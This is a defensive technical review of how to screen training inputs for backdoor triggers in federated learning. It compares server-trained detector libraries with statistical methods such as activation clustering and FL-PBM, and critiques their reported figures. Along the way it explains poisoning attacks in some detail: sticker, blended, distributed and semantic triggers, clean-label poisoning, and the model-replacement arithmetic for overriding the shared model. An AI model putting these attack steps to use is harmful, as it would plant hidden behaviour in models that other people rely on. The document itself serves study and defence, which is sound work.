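# Screening training inputs for backdoor triggers in federated learning

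## Federated training, backdoor triggers and where a check on training inputs sits

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners, such as phone users, hospitals or car fleets. Each owner, called a client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the changed model. A central server combines the copies. Since only the client sees its training data, doctored images on one client can give the shared model a backdoor, which is a hidden rule that gives any image with a certain pattern, the trigger, a label that an attacker chose. Input screening defends against this by checking the training images one by one for triggers and deleting, blurring or relabelling suspicious ones before or during local training.

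### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave the field its name and its standard algorithm, federated averaging. Training runs in rounds. At the start of a round the server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current model, which is a long list of numbers called weights. Each chosen client trains the model on its own examples, often in several passes, and returns the new weights. The server then averages what it receives, and counts each client in proportion to the size of its dataset:

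$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $w_{t+1}^{k}$ denotes the weights that client $k$ returns, $n_k$ the number of training examples it holds, and $n$ the total across the clients in the round.

Suppose three clients hold 100, 300 and 600 examples. After local training, they return values of 0.20, 0.40 and 0.50 for one of the model's weights. Averaging these values by each client's share of the examples gives a new shared value of 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.44, and the next round starts from there.

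The server has to rely on each client to report $n_k$ truthfully. If the client with 100 examples claims 9,100, its share of the average rises from 10% to 91% and the weight comes out at 0.224. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) give every client an equal share for this reason in *BackFed*, a benchmark for backdoor attacks and defences in federated learning. They also found that published studies are split between the two versions of the average, so attack figures from two papers may not be comparable even if the rest of the set-up matches.

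Client datasets also differ in content. Data is called IID (independent and identically distributed) if each client holds a random sample of the whole. Real users' data is non-IID, because one person photographs dogs and another photographs receipts. McMahan and colleagues simulated both cases with MNIST, using 60,000 images of handwritten digits. For the IID split, they shuffled the images and gave 600 to each of 100 clients. For the non-IID split, they sorted the images by digit, cut them into 200 blocks of 300 and gave each client two blocks, so most clients had images of only two digits. With identical training settings, a small image network needed 20 rounds to reach 99% accuracy on the IID split and 229 on the non-IID split.

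Later studies often draw a milder imbalance from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α sets how uneven the split is (lower is more uneven). Dao and colleagues found studies using values from 0.2 to 0.9. The imbalance matters for screening because a harmless image can look out of place on one client. Li, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor attacks and defense mechanisms in federated learning*, give it as one reason why defences designed for centralised training, especially anomaly detection, transfer badly to federated learning.

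### How a trigger gets into a model

The standard example of a backdoor trigger is a sticker on a traffic sign. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) started from 8,612 images of US signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. They pasted a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note on a real sign, near the bottom of copies of some stop signs. They relabeled these copies "speed limit" and trained a sign detector on the mixture, without changing the network's architecture.

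Training pushes a network to fit whatever labels it gets. When stop signs with a yellow square have a different label from plain stop signs, the square is the only feature that reliably separates them, so the network comes to rely on it. In one of their sign networks, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that fired only when the trigger was in the picture, while the other neurons behaved as before. The model classifies an ordinary image much as a model trained without the backdoor would.

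Two measurements describe the outcome. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) covers the triggered inputs:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target class}}{\text{all triggered test inputs}}$$

The target class is the label that the attacker wants, here "speed limit". Gu and colleagues tried three stickers and obtained these figures, in per cent:

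| Sticker | Clean accuracy, average of classes | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | ASR on stop signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest training) | 90.0 | 88.3 | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3 | 82.9 | 90.3 |
| Bomb | 87.1 | 76.3 | 94.2 |
| Flower | 90.2 | 84.7 | 93.7 |

A buyer who tests the yellow-square model on ordinary photographs measures 89.3% accuracy, against 90.0% for an honestly trained model, and has no reason to suspect a problem. The test photographs contain no stickers, so they cannot reveal the behaviour that depends on them. However, the third column shows that accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs fell whichever sticker was used as the trigger, by 12 points for the bomb. Someone with an honestly trained model to compare against might have asked why, but a federated server has no such model. A defender cannot count on such a drop either. In the same paper's experiments with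 handwritten digits and a one-pixel trigger, the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

The backdoor also worked outside the dataset. Gu and colleagues stuck a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

In federated training, the poisoned images first change one client's local model, and averaging then passes a diluted share of that change to the shared model. Honest clients' updates also counteract the change, so an attacker who works only through data has to contribute round after round, preferably from several clients. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) adds that a lone attacker needs more poisoned data, which makes detection easier, and that the backdoor may fade as later rounds overwrite it.

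### Kinds of trigger, and what happens to the label

Attackers can choose from at least five kinds of trigger. A sticker in a fixed place is the easiest to picture and probably the easiest to find.

- A fixed patch is the same small block of pixels on every image. Dao and colleagues use a 5 × 5 block on images of 32 × 32 pixels, about 2.4% of the picture.
- A blended trigger is a second picture mixed faintly into the whole of the first. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, compute each pixel as $\alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$, where $k$ is the trigger and $x$ the original. With α = 0.2, an original pixel of brightness 100 under a trigger pixel of 200 becomes 120.
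- A distributed trigger is a pattern that the attacker cuts into pieces, one for each malicious client. According to Li and colleagues, the complete pattern sets off the backdoor at test time even if it never appeared during training.
- A sample-specific trigger changes with the image it sits on, and can be too faint for a person to notice. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020) contrasts it with most earlier attacks, which used one fixed pattern throughout.
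- A semantic trigger is a feature of the scene itself. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, give the example of a model that takes all purple cars, or all cars with a racing stripe, for birds.

Semantic triggers are objects in the scene, such as a suitable car or a pair of glasses, so an attacker can activate the backdoor without editing pixels. To prepare training images for such an attack, *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) used an instruction-following image-editing model to add black sunglasses to people in existing photographs. The glasses become part of the scene, so a screener has no pasted edge to look for.

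The trigger in the training data can also be weaker than the one used in the attack. Chen and colleagues blended sunglasses into training faces at α = 0.2, which makes the glasses hard for a person to see, then tested the model with the glasses at full strength. In a training set of around 600,000 face images, 57 poisoned images gave an attack success rate above 90%. Someone screening that dataset would have to find roughly one image in ten thousand, each containing only the faint version of the trigger.

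An attacker can give a triggered sample a false label, as with the stop signs (dirty-label poisoning), or leave its label correct (clean-label poisoning). *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (2019) reports a clean-label attack on traffic signs that used a faint wave pattern as the trigger and the 50 km/h speed-limit sign as the target class. The attacker adds the wave only to training images that already belong to the target class. At test time, adding the same wave to signs of several other classes made the network classify them as 50 km/h signs with fairly high probability, and other speed-limit signs were the easiest to convert.

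A screener can look for both the trigger pattern and a mismatch between image and label in a dirty-label sample, but only for the pattern in a clean-label one. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in FL* (2023) observes that federated attackers do not have to keep labels clean, which makes sense where the attacker owns the client and nobody else will read its labels. Clean labels are more useful to an attacker who slips images into the data of an honest client, because that client might check the labels.

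### Where a defence can act, and why the server cannot simply look

A defender can act on the data before local training, on the updates during training, or on the finished model. Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026), who propose their own screening method in *FL-PBM*, describe client-side work on the data as comparatively underexplored. The mix of defences in BackFed supports this. Dao and colleagues selected its 17 defences from methods with public code. Fifteen filter the updates or change how the server averages them, and one acts on the model after averaging. The last runs on the client, but the client-side defences in their classification make local training more robust or add noise to updates rather than pick out suspect images.

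Federated learning is designed to keep training data out of the server's reach, so the server cannot check the data even though it coordinates the training. McMahan and colleagues had in mind all the photos a person takes and everything a person types on a phone, including passwords. Uploading this material for inspection would remove the protection that federated learning is meant to provide. Some systems also hide each client's update through secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the combined update.

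Bagdasaryan and colleagues concluded in 2018 that defences that have to inspect the training data cannot be applied to federated learning, and *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in FL* says the same about methods that investigate data. Both arguments assume that the inspection happens outside the client. A program that examines images on the client's own device, and sends nothing about them to anyone, does not reduce privacy. However, the server then depends on a check that it cannot observe.

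### Who holds the poisoned data

How much that matters depends on the owner of the device. Three cases need separate names.

- A contaminated client is an honest client whose data contains triggered samples it did not make.
- A protocol-compliant attacker poisons its own data but still runs every step the protocol prescribes, including any screening.
- A fully malicious client has an owner who controls its data, its code and the update it sends.

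Chen and colleagues describe how an insider or intruder could contaminate a company's data collection by slipping in a few dozen images, without touching the training. An attacker who follows the protocol resembles what *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in FL* calls a black-box attacker, who can only replace the local dataset. The owner of a fully malicious client can delete the screening step unless trusted hardware prevents it.

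Such an owner can also do more damage than poisoned images could. Suppose the three clients now have equal shares, a shared weight has settled at 0.44, and the attacker wants it to be 0.90. The honest clients return about 0.44 each, so the attacker submits 0.44 + 3 × (0.90 − 0.44) = 1.82, and the average of 1.82, 0.44 and 0.44 is 0.90. Doing this to every weight at once is called model replacement, an attack that Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced. In their word-prediction test with 80,000 participants, 8 compromised clients were enough for the backdoor to work half the time, while poisoning the data alone took 400.

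Researchers disagree about which attacker to plan for. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* treats slow poisoning over many rounds as more realistic than model replacement because it needs no privileged access. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had earlier argued, however, that malware on a phone gives an attacker full control of the learning software, and that existing frameworks do not verify that a client trained correctly. Much of the argument over screening depends on these judgements of plausibility.

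### The competing views

Supporters of detector libraries want the server to train a set of trigger detectors and give them to the clients, who run them on their own images. Others would look for statistical anomalies in each client's data instead of training detectors. Wehbi and colleagues, for example, reduce the images to their main directions of variation, group them into clusters, then exclude the most suspicious and blur the doubtful ones. Another proposal keeps the flagged samples and uses them to clean the finished model. Sceptics argue that no input check can be relied on once the attacker controls the client, and would focus on checking updates and models instead.

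Proposals for screening training inputs differ on who runs the check and whether anyone else can confirm that it ran. They also differ on what to do with a suspected sample. Blurring or relabelling keeps the image for training but may leave the trigger working, while deletion is safer but discards data, which is most harmful for a client that has few examples of a class. Finally, they differ on how well a check works against triggers its designers did not have in mind. These include unseen triggers, of a kind absent from a detector's training data, and triggers from an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the poisoning around it. Detector libraries are particularly vulnerable to adaptive attackers, since any client that receives the detectors can test its own triggers against them.

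## The case for detectors trained by the server and sent to clients

The server is better placed than the clients to train a library of detectors, because it has computing power and staff who can follow the research on attacks. A phone or factory sensor holding a few hundred images can hardly train a good detector, and its owner may never have heard of backdoors. The server has no access to the training images, so it sends the detectors to the clients, which screen their own images without sharing them.

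The check also runs before a client produces an update, so it works even if secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server. Wan, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Data and Model Poisoning Backdoor Attacks on Wireless Federated Learning*, rate the best-known detector library as compatible with secure aggregation. None of the six defences they list for the aggregation step is compatible.

Clients with poisoned data have their own reason to run the detectors, because the poisoned images damage their local models first. Screening also lets them keep most of their data. If 30 of a client's 600 images have a trigger, the client can set those 30 aside and train on the other 570, whereas a server that rejects the client's update loses what the model learned from all 600. A detector trained on trigger patterns can in principle also flag clean-label poisoned samples.

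### Building, sending and updating a library

Any such library needs roughly the same steps, whatever detector it uses.

1. The server collects examples of triggers, such as patches and blended pictures, from published attacks.
2. It takes clean images of the kind the clients probably hold and adds triggers to copies of them. It knows which images are clean and which are triggered because it made the triggered ones itself.
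3. It trains one or more detectors to tell the two groups apart. A detector gives each image a score.
4. It chooses a threshold above which a score counts as an alarm, using clean images that it kept out of the training. If 10 out of 1,000 such images score above 0.8, a threshold of 0.8 gives a false-alarm rate of about 1%.
5. It sends the detectors and thresholds to the clients, who run them before local training.
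6. When a new kind of trigger becomes known, the server trains a detector for it and sends that out as well.

The second step is difficult in federated learning because the server usually has little data of its own. It can use public images instead, but the false-alarm rate from step 4 then holds only for clients whose images resemble the public ones. For instance, if one client's camera prints the date in the corner of every picture, a patch detector might flag all of that client's images.

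Sending the detectors is easier. The server already sends the current model to the chosen clients in each round, so it can send the detectors too. A client trains only when the server picks it, so it receives the newest detectors when it needs them. However, the download is larger, and the client has to do extra computing to run every detector on every image at least once. Wan and colleagues point out that wireless devices are often short of energy and bandwidth. They suggest that the server could favour clients with a good connection and spare computing power, which would help with detection but give the owners of weaker devices less influence on the model.

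A new detector cannot remove a backdoor that the model has already learned, but further training with honest clients may do so if the attacker only poisoned data. Wan and colleagues planted backdoors in a model trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, then continued training for 50 rounds with honest clients only. The attack success rate of a distributed trigger fell from 57% to 23% after 10 rounds and to zero after 50. A backdoor planted by model replacement started at 80% and still worked half the time after 50 rounds. The comparison is uneven, because the attacker controlled half the clients for model replacement but only a fifth for the distributed trigger. Still, the first result suggests that if a detector arrives late but stops further poisoning, honest training could remove the backdoor.

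### The federated filters of Hou and colleagues

The central proposal of this kind is *Mitigating the Backdoor Attack by Federated Filters for Industrial IoT Applications*. In it, Hou, Gao and colleagues (2021) describe a library of detectors, which they call filters, for the industrial Internet of Things (networked machines and sensors in places such as factories). The server builds several filters with explainable AI, a family of methods that show which parts of an input led a model to its decision, and sends them to clients at random to make evasion harder. When a filter flags an image, the client blurs the suspicious area and changes the label instead of deleting the image. Hou and colleagues report that the filters recognised backdoors with an accuracy of "up to 99%".

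According to a survey by Wan and colleagues, the server stores common types of backdoor and trains filters for them from different combinations of a classifier and an explanation method. It sends the filters out with the global model in each round, and an input that exceeds a preset threshold counts as triggered. A second survey, *Interplay between Federated Learning and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Lopez-Ramos, Leiser and colleagues, 2024), says that the classifier decides whether an image probably has a trigger and the explanation method finds the features responsible. The client needs the explanation method because it must locate a trigger before it can blur it.

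Lopez-Ramos and colleagues list five explanation methods that Hou and colleagues tried: backpropagation, guided backpropagation, DeepLIFT, GradCAM and integrated gradients. All five trace a model's output back towards its input. Backpropagation, the simplest, computes how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. GradCAM works from a late layer of the network and produces a coarser heat map. Integrated gradients compares the image $x$ with a neutral baseline $x'$, such as a black picture, and adds up the effect of each pixel $i$ on the way from one to the other:

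$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + t(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

Here $F$ is the model's output, for example a classifier's score for "triggered". The values for all pixels add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. If the score is 0.95 for a suspicious image and 0.05 for the black picture, the values add up to 0.90. If the 25 pixels of a 5 × 5 block account for 0.80 of that, the classifier very likely reacted to the block. A blended trigger covers the whole picture, so the contributions would probably be spread out and give the client no obvious area to blur.

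Hou and colleagues tested the filters with 1,000 simulated clients on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes. That was the largest number of clients in any of the 37 studies that Lopez-Ramos and colleagues reviewed, most of which also used simulated networks. Hou's team tried the explanation methods with different classifiers and varied the proportion of backdoor attacks. Wan and colleagues add that the filters also did well against distributed triggers, but give no figure. Both datasets are standard, which makes the results easier to compare with other work, but their images are very different from those a factory camera takes.

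Several facts that anyone would need to rebuild the library are missing from the abstract and from both surveys:

- how many filters the server trained, and on which trigger patterns;
- where the server's clean images came from, and how many it had;
- the value of the threshold and the rate of false alarms;
- whether the classifier judges the image itself or a heat map made from it;
- whether a client receives one filter or several, and what it does if they disagree.

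It is also somewhat unclear which attackers the design is meant to stop. Hou and colleagues refer to "strong malicious participants" and "advanced attackers" who try to evade the defence, but Wan and colleagues list as a limitation that it assumes a black-box attacker, which excludes fully malicious clients.

### What "up to 99%" leaves open

"Up to" describes the best result among many combinations of two datasets, several classifiers and five explanation methods, and the best of many is usually better than the typical one. The average could be 98% or 80%. The figure also comes without a list of the triggers involved, so it doesn't show how well the filters would work on unseen triggers. Separate evidence addresses that question.

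Accuracy also combines two kinds of error, missed triggers and false alarms on clean images, so two detectors with 99% accuracy can differ greatly in how often they make each. In an extreme case, Chen and colleagues needed only 57 poisoned images in a face dataset of about 600,000 to create a working backdoor. A detector that never raised an alarm would classify about 99.99% of those images correctly but find no triggers.

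Suppose instead that a detector finds 99% of triggered images and raises a false alarm on 1% of clean ones. If $\pi$ is the share of images with a trigger, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then the share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

The same detector gives very different results depending on how common triggers are:

| Share of images with a trigger | Share of alarms that are correct |
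|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 5% | 84% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.0095% (57 in 600,000) | 0.9% |

In the last row, the detector flags about 6,000 clean faces along with about 56 poisoned ones. Deleting 1% of a large dataset probably reduces accuracy only slightly if the false alarms are scattered evenly. It reduces accuracy more if they fall mainly on one class or one client, as with the camera that prints dates. Having a person check every flagged image would be impractical. Hou and colleagues varied the proportion of backdoor attacks in their tests, so they may well have measured some of these effects, but the surveys do not include the separate results.

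The number of filters matters for a similar reason. Suppose a client runs five filters, each with a false-alarm rate of 1%, and flags an image if any of them does. If their errors are independent, the combined rate is $1 - 0.99^5$, or about 4.9%. A client with 570 clean images would then get about 28 false alarms, compared with about 6 from a single filter. Requiring several filters to agree would reduce false alarms, but might miss a trigger that only one filter is built to detect. A library that grows with every new attack will eventually face this trade-off.

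### What later work has done with the filters

Later surveys have mostly described the filters without retesting them. *A Survey on XAI for 5G and Beyond Security* (2022) presents the high recognition rates as a claim by Hou and colleagues, which seems appropriate because the figures come only from the method's designers.

In 2023, Wan and colleagues ran their own comparison of three defences, one from each stage of training. The client-side defence makes training more stable and does not look for triggers. The backdoor still worked on 9.7% of triggered inputs with this defence, 1.1% with one that acts during aggregation, and 0.2% with one that acts afterwards. They concluded that defences on the server are probably stronger than those on clients. But they tested the client-side defence against data poisoning and the two server-side defences against model poisoning, and they did not test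 the filters, so the comparison is not evidence for or against a detector library.

By 2025 the filters had dropped out of some overviews. Li and colleagues discuss only one local-training defence in that part of their survey, FLIP, which asks trusted clients to make the model resistant to triggers instead of identifying suspicious images. Each trusted client computes a trigger that could work on the model, adds it to some of its own images and keeps the correct labels, so that the model learns to ignore such patterns. Li and colleagues warn that FLIP may fail if the attacker's trigger differs a lot from the one the client computed, a weakness it shares with a library. Dao and colleagues' BackFed benchmark does not independently test the filters.

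### Classifying models instead of images

A server can also train a detector and keep it instead of sending it to clients. In *GAN-inspired Defense Against Backdoor Attack on Federated Learning Systems*, Palanisamy Sundar, Li and colleagues (2023) built a classifier that estimates whether a client's model update contains a backdoor, without using the training images directly.

Finding enough backdoored models to train such a classifier is difficult. Palanisamy Sundar and colleagues borrowed an idea from generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces fakes and another learns to spot them. In each round, the server asks a random group of clients to produce the fakes by training backdoored models, and tells each client the trigger's size, shape, colour and position, as well as the target class. Another group trains normally, and the classifier learns to tell the two kinds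 of update apart.

Attackers could spoil this by sending a clean model when the server asks for a backdoored one. The server therefore tests every supposedly backdoored model on a small set of its own images, with and without the assigned trigger. For CIFAR-10, it accepts the model as an example only if the average probability of the target class is below 0.3 without the trigger and above 0.4 with it. Attackers could also send a backdoored model as a normal one, so the server pulls extreme parameter values in half of the normal updates towards the rest before using them as clean examples.

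The server multiplies each update by the trained classifier's estimate of the probability that it is clean, so an update rated 95% likely to contain a backdoor is scaled to 5% of its original size.

Palanisamy Sundar and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, a tenth of them malicious. Each client held images from five of the ten classes. The method reduced the attack success rate from 99.4% without a defence to 2.1%, and clean accuracy from 88.3% to 86.9%. The best of four earlier defences in the same test left an attack success rate of 37.1%. These results are better documented than those for the filters, but the paper puts the highest attack success rate over all rounds below 8% in one place and below 5% in another.

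The two approaches protect against different things. The server runs the model classifier itself, so a fully malicious client cannot switch it off. But the server has to see each client's update separately, which secure aggregation is meant to prevent. The classifier is also crude with contaminated clients. In the earlier example, where 30 of 600 images contain the trigger, an update judged 95% likely to be backdoored also loses most of what the model learned from the 570 clean images.

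The server can train the library's filters before the first round, while the model classifier has to learn from updates as they come in. On CIFAR-10, the classifier's precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was only a little above 0.6 when first measured, after 10 rounds. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits that the clients sorted into smiling and not smiling, precision took about 120 rounds to reach 1. Honest clients also have to spend time training models that nobody will use for their original purpose.

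Both designs depend on which triggers the server's operators think of. Palanisamy Sundar and colleagues vary size, shape, colour and position, and report some success with patches outside the sizes used in training, but these triggers are still patches. A detector can also be trained without any triggers. Li and colleagues describe one for model updates. The server trains models on clean public data and teaches a second network to compress and reconstruct the resulting updates. It then flags any client's update that this network reconstructs badly. Someone screening images can similarly look for samples that do not fit with the rest of a client's data.

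## The case for finding triggered samples by statistics, without trained detectors

Statistical screening starts with the images a client already holds. If most images labelled "speed limit" show speed-limit signs but some show stop signs with a yellow square, the stop signs should form a separate group. A program can look for that group without a description of the trigger. The server therefore doesn't need to build and maintain a library of detectors, and the client doesn't need a set of images known to be clean, which few phone owners or factories could supply.

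### Why triggered samples should form a group

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard form of the argument. A backdoored network gives the same label to a genuine speed-limit sign and to a stop sign with a sticker, but it responds to the features of a speed-limit sign in the first case and to those of a stop sign together with the sticker in the second. This difference should be visible in the activations, the numbers that the network's neurons produce for each image.

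The method trains a network on the untrusted data and records the activations of its last hidden layer. It groups these by label, compresses each group to ten dimensions and splits it in two with k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each point to the nearer of two centres. The split was almost 100% accurate on handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned, and it made no errors on traffic signs.

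Chen, Carvalho and colleagues tested whether variety within a class would confuse such a method. They merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with triggered 4s, 5s and 6s, and accuracy stayed at 99.9%. They suggest that the network must learn to tell the source class from the target class to classify ordinary images, but doesn't need to learn differences within a class, so its activations emphasize differences between the classes over those within them.

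These methods don't require examples of triggers, but they do require an assumption about the data or the attack. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that finding backdoored examples is an ill-defined task without one. Clustering methods assume that triggered and clean samples separate in the space where the method compares them. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) describes poisoning designed to break that assumption.

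### How FL-PBM splits a class

FL-PBM, which Wehbi and colleagues published in March 2026, applies this idea on federated clients. It screens each label's data separately before local training, in trusted hardware that is meant to stop a client's owner from altering the screening.

The client first adds a harmless pattern, the benign trigger, to every image in the class. It then applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the main ways in which the images differ. Each image is a list of pixel values $x$, and the client computes

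$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}(x-\mu)(x-\mu)^\top, \qquad \Sigma\phi = \lambda\phi, \qquad z = \phi_k^\top x$$

where $D$ is the set of images and $\mu$ their average. The matrix $\Sigma$ records which pixels vary together. Each eigenvector $\phi$ is a pattern of pixels that brighten or darken jointly, and $\lambda$ measures how much of the variation follows that pattern. The client keeps the $k$ patterns with the largest $\lambda$, collected in $\phi_k$, and describes each image by its $k$ coordinates $z$. A later step places the images in a plane, which suggests that $k$ is 2.

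Next, the client fits a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the points as coming from two bell-shaped clouds:

$$p(z) = w_1\,\mathcal{N}(z \mid \mu_1, \Sigma_1) + w_2\,\mathcal{N}(z \mid \mu_2, \Sigma_2)$$

Each cloud has a weight $w$, a centre and a spread, and the client assigns each image to the cloud more likely to have produced it. The clouds may be long and thin or differ in size, whereas k-means works best with compact groups. The client treats the larger cluster as clean and the smaller as suspicious.

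A two-part mixture divides any set of points in two, even if every image is clean, so the client also has to check that the division means something. For this it uses the silhouette score. Let $a(i)$ be the average distance from image $i$ to the others in its own cluster, and $b(i)$ the average distance to the images in the other cluster. Then

$$\psi(i) = \frac{b(i)-a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\,b(i)\}}$$

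and the score for the class is the average over all its images. An image at an average distance of 2 from its own cluster and 8 from the other scores 0.75. Wehbi and colleagues accept the division only if the average exceeds 0.9.

If the division passes, the client removes the benign trigger and drops the smaller cluster from training. It also blurs parts of those remaining images that are closest to the dropped ones.

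The benign trigger's contribution is unclear. Wehbi and colleagues say that it sets a controlled baseline and makes irregularities easier to see. But if the client adds the same pattern to every image, the average $\mu$ shifts by that pattern too, so $x - \mu$ and therefore $\Sigma$ don't change. If the pattern replaces pixels instead, those pixels no longer vary, and a trigger underneath would disappear from the analysis. The step could help in some other way, for instance if the client compares stamped copies with the originals, but the paper doesn't test the method without it.

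### What pixels can reveal

FL-PBM departs from the original argument in an important way by analysing pixels instead of a trained network's activations. Wehbi and colleagues justify PCA with earlier work on spectral signatures, which are statistical traces of poisoning, but that work also looked for them in a network's learned features.

A small trigger adds little to the variance of the raw pixels. Suppose the images are greyscale, 32 × 32 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, and the trigger changes 15 pixels by 0.25 each. The squared distance between an image with the trigger and the same image without it is 15 × 0.25² = 0.94. Even if half the images have the trigger, it adds only 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.94 ≈ 0.23 to the variance. If the images also differ in overall brightness, with a standard deviation of 0.2, that adds 1,024 × 0.2² ≈ 41. The leading components would then describe lighting, and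 PCA would discard the minor components that contain the trigger.

FL-PBM therefore probably detects wrong labels more than triggers. A stop sign labelled "speed limit" differs from the other images in that class over a large part of the picture, and that difference can reach the leading components. The kind of trigger would then matter little in a dirty-label attack. A clean-label attack adds no signs from other classes, and Wehbi and colleagues did not test one.

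Wrong labels can also be hard to find in pixels. For comparison with their own method, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues clustered the raw images of handwritten digits. The table gives accuracy and the F1 score, which combines the share of poisoned samples found with the share of alarms that are correct.

| What the method clusters | Share of each class poisoned | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
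| Activations | 10% | 99.97% | 99.96% |
| Raw images | 10% | 58.6% | 15.8% |
| Raw images | 33% | 90.8% | 86.4% |

Labeling every image clean would have been about 90% accurate in the middle row. Detection from raw images worked much better once a third of the class was poisoned, because the triggered samples then accounted for more of the variation. These tests used k-means and a different compression method, so the figures do not carry over directly to FL-PBM, but they suggest that it should detect heavy poisoning more easily than light poisoning.

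### The traffic-sign experiments

Wehbi and colleagues tested heavy poisoning on the ten largest classes from each of two collections of traffic-sign photographs, the German GTSRB and the Belgian BTSC. They trained LeNet-5, a small image network, for 200 rounds. Each round used 40 of 100 clients for GTSRB and 20 of 100 for BTSC, and 30% of the selected clients were malicious. Each malicious client added a half-transparent triangle, 5 pixels along a side, to the corner of 30% to 70% of its source-class images and relabeled them as the target class.

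In the non-IID tests, clients with German signs held three to six classes of 100 to 200 images each, and clients with Belgian signs held three or four classes of 30 to 60 images each. In the IID tests, every client held all ten classes, with 150 German or 30 Belgian images per class.

The comparison covers three alternatives. FedAvg is federated averaging with no defence. Wang, Zhai and colleagues (2023) introduced RDFL in *An adaptive robust defending algorithm against backdoor attacks in federated learning*. It groups clients' models by similarity, removes suspicious ones, then limits the size of the remaining updates and adds noise. LPSF, also from 2023, prunes connections inside a network.

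Each cell below gives the attack success rate followed by clean accuracy, both in per cent. The text gives round-200 figures only for FL-PBM, so the other columns use the latest round with figures in the text. "Early" means the first part of training, and a dash means the text has no figure for that stage.

| Signs and split | Attack | FL-PBM, end of training | FedAvg | LPSF | RDFL | Round for the last three |
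|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, IID | 1→1 | about 5 / over 93 | over 90 / 91 | 60 / under 90 | 20 / 94 | 100 |
| German, IID | N→1 | under 5 / over 93 | over 90 / 93 | 60 / – | 30 / 96 | 100 |
| German, non-IID | 1→1 | about 0 / 90 | 100 / 90 | 55 / – | – / 32 | 100 |
| German, non-IID | N→1 | about 0 / over 86 | over 90 / under 30 | 70 / under 50 | 45 / 55 | early |
| Belgian, IID | 1→1 | about 0 / over 97* | over 80 / under 80 | 60 / under 50 | 40 / 97 | early |
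| Belgian, IID | N→1 | about 0 / over 96 | over 80 / 80 | 68 / over 95 | 45 / 70 | early |
| Belgian, non-IID | 1→1 | 0 / 89 | over 90 / 60 | 80 / 95 | under 20 / 55 | early |
| Belgian, non-IID | N→1 | about 0 / 86 | over 90 / 62 | 60 / – | 35 / 65 | early |

*Clean accuracy at round 100.

Clean accuracy normally rises during training, so the early figures make the other methods look worse than they would at the end. Across all tests, Wehbi and colleagues report final attack success rates of 90 to 100% for FedAvg, 50 to 70% for LPSF and 29 to 80% for RDFL. The 20% they report for RDFL at round 100 in the first row is below that range. Even so, FL-PBM is much better than the other methods at stopping the backdoor.

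FL-PBM does not always have the highest clean accuracy. On the Belgian non-IID signs, LPSF reached nearly 95% in the early rounds of the 1→1 test, while FL-PBM finished at 89%. In the second row, RDFL reached 96% by round 100, when FL-PBM's accuracy is reported only as "above 90%". But on the German non-IID signs, FL-PBM and undefended training both reached 90%, so the screening seems to have had little effect on accuracy there.

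The near-zero figures come from 400 triggered test images for the German signs and 200 for the Belgian ones. If none of 200 independent tests succeeds, the true rate could still be about 1.5%, which would hardly change the conclusion.

The data may also make deleting images look less harmful than it is. If 100 clients took part in the German IID test as well, they held 100 × 10 × 150 = 150,000 images in total. *SCRUB-FL* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) puts the training set at just over 50,000 images across all 43 classes. Many clients must then have had copies of the same photograph, so when one client deleted a clean image by mistake, others probably still trained on it. When a hospital or factory deletes its only images of a rare case, other clients have no copies to train on.

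The paper describes the two attacks in the table inconsistently. The set-up lists "one-to-n and n-to-n" attacks, but the results are for one-to-one and N-to-one. In one passage, N-to-one means several triggers that each lead to the same class, but in the formal definition it means several triggers that work only in combination. The set-up describes only one trigger, a triangle. The N→1 rows are therefore weak evidence that FL-PBM works against several triggers at once.

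The results also don't report what share of triggered images the screening catches or what share of clean images it discards, which are the most direct measures of a screening method. A low attack success rate shows that the whole procedure worked in these tests, but FL-PBM both deletes and blurs images, and no test uses either step alone. No attacker in the tests adapted its images to the screening.

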